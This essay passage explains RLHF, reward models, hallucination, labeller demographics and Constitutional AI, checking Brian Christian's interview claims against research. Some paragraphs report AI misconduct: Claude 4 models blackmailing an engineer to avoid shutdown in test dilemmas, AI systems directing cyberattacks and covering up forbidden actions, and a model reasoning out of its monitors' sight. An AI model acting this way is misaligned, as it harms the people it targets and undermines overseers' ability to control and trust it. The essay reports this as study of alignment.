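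Christian left out an earlier step. For InstructGPT, the model in their paper, Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that labellers had written. The labellers then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Nine answers make 36 pairs, so his "tens of thousands" of data points is about right for prompts but too low for comparisons.

If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is

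P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1 and the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. With equal scores it is 50%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these chances fit the labellers' choices as well as possible.

Christian said that this number is "literally an Elo score", like a chess player's rating. The formula is the same apart from the units. In chess, a lead of *d* rating points gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so one point of reward equals about 174 Elo points. In both systems, predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 100 to every rating changes no prediction.

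But a chess rating comes from a player's results, while a reward model calculates a score from the text of an answer. It can therefore score answers that nobody has compared, which retraining depends on. Labellers also compare only answers to the same prompt, so a poem that scores 2 isn't necessarily better than a recipe that scores 1. Chess ratings are meant to put all players on one scale.

Christian said the reward model was reliable "with certain footnotes". Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted labellers' choices about 72% of the time, and about 70% of the time for labellers whose choices weren't in the training data. Two labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

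Since the score is only an estimate of what people like, retraining can go the way of the soccer player and find answers that score well for bad reasons. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that had imitated the labellers:

reward = *r* − *β* ln(*p*_new / *p*_old)

Here *p*_old and *p*_new are the probabilities of that answer before and after retraining. With *β* set to 0.02, an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely loses about 0.14.

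Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. The retraining took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The results were more mixed on the faults Christian had mentioned. When the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but more when the prompt asked for biased text. It did no better than GPT-3 on two standard tests of bias.

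### "Hallucination"

Christian thought it was "a little bit intellectually dishonest" to say that a language model hallucinates. As far as the system knows, he said, it is predicting a document that already exists, but people use it to write something new and then expect the result to be true. Chavez agreed that the word describes the machine as if it were a person, though the phrase "as far as it knows" also does this.

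The objection holds for a model that has only been pretrained. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote a mock dialogue about the taste of enlightenment, which is a plausible guess at how a document containing that question might continue. InstructGPT answered that there was no clear answer, but that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain out of its altered state. Its developers had trained it to answer people's questions, so it is fair to call this a false answer. They suspected that its training had included too few questions with false premises.

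*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, also goes against Christian's account. They argue that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable, because facts such as a stranger's birthday follow no pattern. But they think the errors persist because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns 0. This is an alignment problem in Christian's sense, because developers are rewarding something other than what they want.

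*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examined the internal workings of a Claude model and found that it declines by default to answer questions about people, but that recognising a name suppresses this default. Sometimes the model recognises a name but lacks the facts, and then it makes something up. So the model has an internal signal related to whether it has the answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is merely continuing a document. Christian was right that "hallucination" is a poor word, but "guessing" seems more accurate than "predicting a document".

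### Whose preferences

Vaidya said that RLHF creates another alignment problem, because it aligns the model to a focus group. Christian agreed. He recalled that OpenAI's papers had something like a nutrition label for the labellers, and that they were mostly men aged 25 to 34 from Bangladesh and the Philippines. Vaidya repeated this as a fact and called it "damn scary".

It isn't quite what Ouyang and colleagues reported. They employed about 40 labellers, and 19 answered a voluntary survey:

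| | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Male | 50% |
| Female | 44% |
| Aged 25–34 | 47% |
| Aged 18–24 | 26% |
| Filipino | 22% |
| Bangladeshi | 22% |
| American | 17% |
| Undergraduate or master's degree | 89% |

Christian seems to have taken the most common answer to each question and combined them into one person. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up only 44% of the respondents, so young men from those countries can't have been the majority. OpenAI's labellers also changed between projects. In the survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 38% of respondents were male, and the group leaned White and American.

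His broader point still holds. Ouyang and colleagues say that their labellers don't represent everyone the models will affect, and that they aren't claiming to have found the right source of preferences. Labellers who hadn't contributed training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, which is mildly reassuring, but both groups came from the same two suppliers.

Christian also spoke of a "values sandwich", in which product managers in Silicon Valley add their own values to the labellers'. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same labellers would presumably have trained a different model if they had followed the second instructions throughout. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, many of whom came from a waiting list that had started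 with OpenAI employees.

Disagreement among labellers creates a further problem. If 60% prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, the reward model fits this best with a score difference of ln(60/40), about 0.41, which records the split accurately. Retraining then maximizes reward. With *β* at 0.02, the penalty formula reaches its maximum when the odds of A over B are e^(0.41/0.02) times what they were, a factor of several hundred million. Real training stops well short of that but moves in the same direction, so an answer preferred by a modest majority of a few dozen contractors can become the one the model nearly always gives. Christian said there was "a hegemonic power to these systems", which recalls his worry about monoculture the year before.

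Ouyang and colleagues suggest training models that different groups can adapt to their own values, which resembles Christian's earlier idea of a separate model for each judge. They note that such models might still affect everyone else, and that someone would have to decide which groups get one.

### Written principles

Christian then turned to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written list of principles. He said, mistakenly, that labellers are asked which of several continuations better upholds the principles. Yuntao Bai and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), gave that job to a language model. The model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using the principles, and they trained it on the new versions. A model then compared pairs of answers against a principle, and its choices trained the reward model. People still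 compared answers for helpfulness, but not for harmlessness. Christian's description is closer to Sparrow, a DeepMind model he mentioned later, for which people judged whether answers broke written rules.

The mistake matters for his sandwich because human labellers could soften or reinterpret a principle they found silly. When a model judges instead, the people who write the principles have more influence, and so does whatever the model learned about words like "harmful" in its earlier training. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways instead of listing standalone principles. Outsiders can argue with reasons more easily than with a bare list, but Anthropic still decides what the constitution says.

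### Philosophers and auditors

Chavez worried that computer scientists were learning too little philosophy. Christian answered that one person might not be able to have all the relevant expertise, and that AI companies had become some of the biggest employers of new philosophy PhDs. He named his friend Iason Gabriel at DeepMind, who had done humanitarian work, and Amanda Askell at Anthropic. Chavez asked whether the companies kept their philosophers in the attic. Christian replied that the philosophers were writing papers with the engineers, Gabriel on Sparrow and Askell on Constitutional AI.

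Askell also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, which cites Gabriel's distinctions between aligning a system to people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, but focuses on users' inferred intentions "for simplicity". The philosophers were clearly involved, but co-authorship doesn't show how often they changed what a company built.

Christian said he had no clear view on regulation, though he thought some was appropriate. He looked to aviation, which he had been discussing with people in the industry. Aviation has a government regulator, industry groups, and insurers that can enforce safety norms. Airlines that agree to carry each other's passengers also have a stake in the safety of each other's planes, so they accept audits by the same third party. He expected AI to end up with several such layers of oversight, none sufficient alone.

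One of those layers, outside auditing, is now being added. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that, so the auditors may start before they know what to check for. The incentive also differs from the one Christian described, where an airline wants its partner audited because its own passengers will be on the partner's planes. AI companies mostly compete for the same customers, and the commitments are voluntary, so the pressure has to come from the government or insurers.

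Christian didn't mention accident investigation, although he had relied on it for his Uber example. The NTSB investigates plane and car crashes without assigning blame, and publishes its findings. People outside Uber know from those findings that the software discarded Herzberg's path each time it changed her label.

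## The 2024 written interviews: progress on alignment and the missing model of human choice

Christian gave two written interviews in April 2024. The US National Academies, which had given him a science communication award in 2022, published the first on 1 April. Oxford's alumni site published the second on 10 April, and it is largely about the doctorate he had just begun.

### Better than he expected

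When Hamilton asked whether alignment was still possible, Christian answered that RLHF and Constitutional AI, the methods behind ChatGPT and Claude, had been "more successful than I would have imagined even a couple years ago". He added that nobody knew how well they would work on more capable models, and that people would still have to decide whose values to use.

Some people inside the companies hold similar views. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", but that he was still very worried about future ones.

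The methods could fall short, as they did with Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down in fictional ethical dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mostly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas the dilemmas had the models using software tools to act on their own. So alignment training can fail because a model is given a new kind of task, not only because it becomes more capable.

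Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved across three such dilemmas:

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | about 1% |
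| A small set in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | about 1% |

The last set was 28 times smaller than the one above it and resembled the test much less, but it produced the best results on a broader audit. Training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in that kind of audit, so a developer who looked only at the test could easily have thought the problem was solved.

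These results suggest that a modest amount of the right training can carry over to a new kind of situation. But they come from older models, and Christian's doubt still stands two and a half years later. Describing Anthropic's overall experience, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other systems had also directed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. A recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers who check a model by reading its reasoning may miss more.

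### Universities, governments and judges

Christian told Hamilton that governments were starting to pay attention to AI policy, and he was encouraged by the new AI Safety Institutes in Britain and the United States. Both governments have since dropped "safety" from the names. The British institute is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

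He told Wood that academia also had an important role, because many of the ideas behind AI safety had started there. He wanted institutions with different incentives and timescales to work on alignment. Although a university can't raise billions of dollars overnight, shareholders can't vote to abolish it.

Universities may well outlast AI companies, though their research groups often depend on short-term grants. University researchers also have less access to companies' models and data. Kutasov and colleagues could retrain Claude because they worked with Anthropic's models and data, while Christian's later studies relied on models that companies had released for anyone to download.

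He also hoped that *The Alignment Problem* could serve as a "machine-learning 101" for professionals who never trained to use AI. His examples were a judge who has been on the bench for decades and suddenly has to use risk scores, and a doctor with diagnostic models that are "incredible but unreliable". An introduction like this would help the judge ask what records a score was based on, but the judge would still need data on how past cases turned out to learn how often the score is wrong about defendants like the one in court.

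### An IOU for a model of human choice

Christian makes his main new argument in the Oxford interview. He said that most AI systems assume people are "essentially rational utility maximisers", who choose whatever is best for them overall. But people have addictions and act on impulse, which is why supermarkets put chocolate bars by the checkouts. He felt that computer scientists had written "a giant IOU" that read "insert actual model of human decision making here".

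The IOU is about the gap between what people choose and what they want, while the producers' notes for Christian's 2025 episode of SHIFT describe the more familiar gap between what people say they want and what they mean.

"Most AI systems" is too broad, since a program that labels photographs doesn't need any theory of human choice. The criticism applies to systems that learn from people's choices, including chatbots trained with RLHF. Even these usually allow for some mistakes. They assume that people are noisily rational, or "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that people are more likely to choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones. If option *i* gives a person reward *R*ᵢ, the chance of choosing it is

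P(*i*) = e^(*βR*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*βR*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the options. Here *β* is the rationality parameter, which sets how consistently the person picks the better option. If two options are worth 2 and 1, someone with a *β* of 0 picks the better one half the time, someone with a *β* of 1 picks it 73% of the time, and someone with a *β* of 3 picks it 95% of the time. With two options and a *β* of 1, this is the same formula that reward models use to predict labellers' choices.

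In this formula, the better option is always the more likely choice, but an impulse can make a person more likely to choose the worse one. Suppose a chocolate bar gives a shopper 3 units of pleasure now and 5 units of regret later, so buying it is worth −2 overall, and not buying it is worth 0. At the checkout the shopper thinks only of the pleasure, so with a *β* of 1 the chance of buying is 1 / (1 + e^−3), or 95%.

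A system that assumes noisy rationality will infer from these purchases that buying chocolate is worth ln(95/5), or about 3, more than not buying it. This estimate correctly reflects the pleasure but leaves out the regret. If the system's job is to help the shopper, it will offer more chocolate, and observing more purchases will make it more confident in its estimate.

Choosing a different *β* doesn't fix this. The estimate falls to 1.5 with a *β* of 2 and rises to 6 with a *β* of 0.5, but with any positive *β* the system infers that the shopper is better off with the chocolate. Simulations in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) showed the same limitation. Estimating *β* from people's behaviour helped but could not always account for systematic biases.

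In *Human irrationality* (2021), a simulated person crossing a grid heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for them to consider. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse. Across the simulations, using the wrong model of the person did far more harm than the irrationality did. When the observer knew how the person was irrational, the irrationality sometimes made the person's preferences easier to infer. This supports Christian's complaint about the missing model of human choice.

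He exaggerated when he said there was "no real way of accounting for this". Researchers had been modelling people with false beliefs and other biases since at least 2018. But in 2026, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* still described a single fixed *β* as the standard approach. It proposes assuming a lower *β* for choices likely to reflect a bias, so that those choices count for less.

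The shopper example shows how this could work. Suppose the system also has shopping lists that the shopper writes at home, with the regret in mind, and 12% of them include chocolate. If the system has as many lists as checkout visits and treats both as equally reliable, it estimates that buying is worth 0.14, which would mean the shopper hardly cares either way. If it assumes a *β* of 0.1 at the checkout, the estimate becomes −1.6, close to the true −2. But someone has to specify that the lists are more reliable, and that is part of the model that Christian says is missing.

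### Sour grapes

Christian was also questioning the idea of reward in his research. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that things simply have a reward value and that people act to obtain it. His counterexample was Aesop's fox, who can't jump high enough to reach some grapes and declares that they were sour anyway. Christian interprets this as the fox changing the value of the grapes. He wanted to find out how people revise the value of a goal, and of the alternatives, to suit the plan they have chosen.

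The fable alone doesn't refute the standard model. Suppose the grapes are worth 5 to the fox and the effort of each jump subtracts 1. If the fox thinks it has an even chance of reaching them, a jump is worth 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5. After a few failures it may lower the chance to one in ten, which makes a jump worth 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5. The fox should then walk away even if the grapes are still worth 5. A better test would be to pick the grapes and offer them to the fox. It will eat them if it has only given up on jumping, but not if it has stopped wanting them.

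If people change what they value in this way, a system that learned the fox's preferences in the morning would fetch the grapes and one that learned them in the afternoon would not, even though both had learned correctly. A system whose objective is to leave people satisfied might also talk the fox out of wanting grapes, because that is easier than fetching them.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) raises a related problem for RLHF. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for the one they rejected. Many people don't notice and defend the choice they never made. The paper applies this test to people who compare chatbot answers. RLHF treats each comparison as a noisy measurement of how good the answers are, which is hard to justify if labellers would defend either answer.

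However, a model of choice can be wrong and still be useful. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) tested several simulated biases and found that small errors in the model of the person did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward when certain conditions were likely to hold. If so, AI developers can benefit from gradual improvements without first having a complete theory of human decisions. RLHF provides some practical support for this, since it made chatbots much more useful despite its crude assumptions.

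This reply is weaker when the errors are large. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that if a model can't explain someone's behaviour even when the reward is known, it can't be used to infer the correct reward from that behaviour. The noisily rational model is probably good enough for learning which of two explanations of photosynthesis people find clearer, because they have little reason to regret their choice, but it is much less suitable for learning from what people do compulsively.

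### Two hundred lifetimes a day

When Wood asked whether the future of AI frightened him, Christian said he was partly concerned that AI might give people more power "in the wrong way", by serving only one part of the self. He gave the example of TikTok, saying that its American users spend roughly 5 billion minutes a day on it, almost two hundred waking lifetimes, and that this serves "the impulsive self".

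His arithmetic is right. Someone who lives for 80 years and is awake for 16 hours a day has about 28 million waking minutes (80 × 365 × 16 × 60), and 5 billion minutes divided by that is about 178 lifetimes. The same total sounds less dramatic as an average of about 15 minutes a day for each person in the United States.

But the total doesn't show how much of the viewing is impulsive. A company that treats every minute as evidence of what people want makes the same mistake as the system that watched the shopper. Christian's reading also goes further than the total supports, because some people presumably watch TikTok on purpose and are glad they did. It would be more informative to ask viewers the next day whether they would spend the time the same way again, or to see what limit they choose when they can set one in advance.

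An AI that always sided with people's plans over their impulses would sometimes serve them badly, because some plans are too strict. A person who abandons a diet on holiday may be making a sensible decision. Letting users decide when a limit should apply seems safer than letting a company decide whether to serve their plans or their impulses.

### A "consensus" prose style

Hamilton asked Christian what worried him about AI as an author. He said it would be disruptive if language models drove the value of being good with words to zero. But he thought personal and distinctive writing would become more valuable if more and more text came from "a single default voice", a sort of "consensus" style.

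There is some evidence of a default voice, though "consensus" may be the wrong word. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares base models, which have only been through pretraining, with versions that were trained further to be good assistants, a step called post-training. When both continued the same opening passages, the post-trained models' writing was less like human text, as measured by how many exact phrases it shared with a large collection of human writing. According to the paper, the examples used in post-training are polished, structured and chosen to please raters. So the default voice seems closer to a house style than to an average of how people write.

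This doesn't show that different companies' models sound alike, because a novelist who avoided stock phrases would also share fewer of them with other people's writing. It also doesn't show that readers will pay more for a personal style, the more hopeful half of Christian's prediction.

### His own research as a test

Christian has since published several papers on related questions, including one in 2026 about the risks of judging an AI system by a pass/fail performance metric. Two others more directly test what he said in the interviews.

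He co-wrote the first, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), with several dozen others. The team collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses, and tested how well language models could predict each response. If a model gave a probability of *p* to what the person actually did, its error was −ln *p*. The best model had an average error of 1.557, the same as if it had given every actual response a probability of about 21%.

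Base models nearly always predicted people better than their post-trained versions. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason, but they grew with newer models. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models got better at predicting people.

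The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn human biases from human text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If they are right, pretraining supplies part of the model of human decisions that Christian was asking for, and developers remove some of it when they turn a base model into an assistant.

Post-training doesn't have to have this effect. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model that researchers had trained on some of these experiments. On tasks it had not trained on, it predicted people's behaviour 0.28 standard deviations better than it had before that training. But a model like Centaur could correctly predict that the shopper will buy chocolate 95% of the time without any information about the regret. Better predictions of behaviour are useful, but they provide only part of the missing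 model of human choice.

The models are also better at describing people in general than at describing individuals. Giving them a participant's age, gender, nationality and other details raised or lowered the accuracy of their predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations.

The second paper bears on whose values a model ends up with. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma models. They had the reward models score every possible one-word answer to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

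They then compared words about individual achievement, such as "success", with words about relationships, such as "love". For questions about the best thing, the reward models built on Llama ranked achievement words higher and relationship words lower than those built on Gemma did, with differences of about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from Gemma's models included five relationship words and no achievement words. Llama's models averaged 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words, so they also favoured relationships, but less strongly.

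The same difference appeared in the original Llama and Gemma models before anyone had trained them on preferences. To see whether preference data could remove it, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed after more than 630,000, though that team used a training method that may preserve more of the original model.

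Christian had told Hamilton that the question of whose values to use was inescapable. This study suggests that part of the answer is the people who wrote the pretraining text. Their influence would be a problem even if labellers were perfectly rational, so a better model of human choice would not solve it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in language models themselves, where two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had earlier trained on different documents about how they should behave.

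One-word answers are a narrow test of values, and Christian and colleagues trained only small reward models. But they also compared the probabilities that Llama and Gemma models gave to "Freedom" and "Love", using 21 pairs of models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size. If reward models follow the same pattern, developers may need more preference data to correct larger models, which is one way that RLHF could scale badly.
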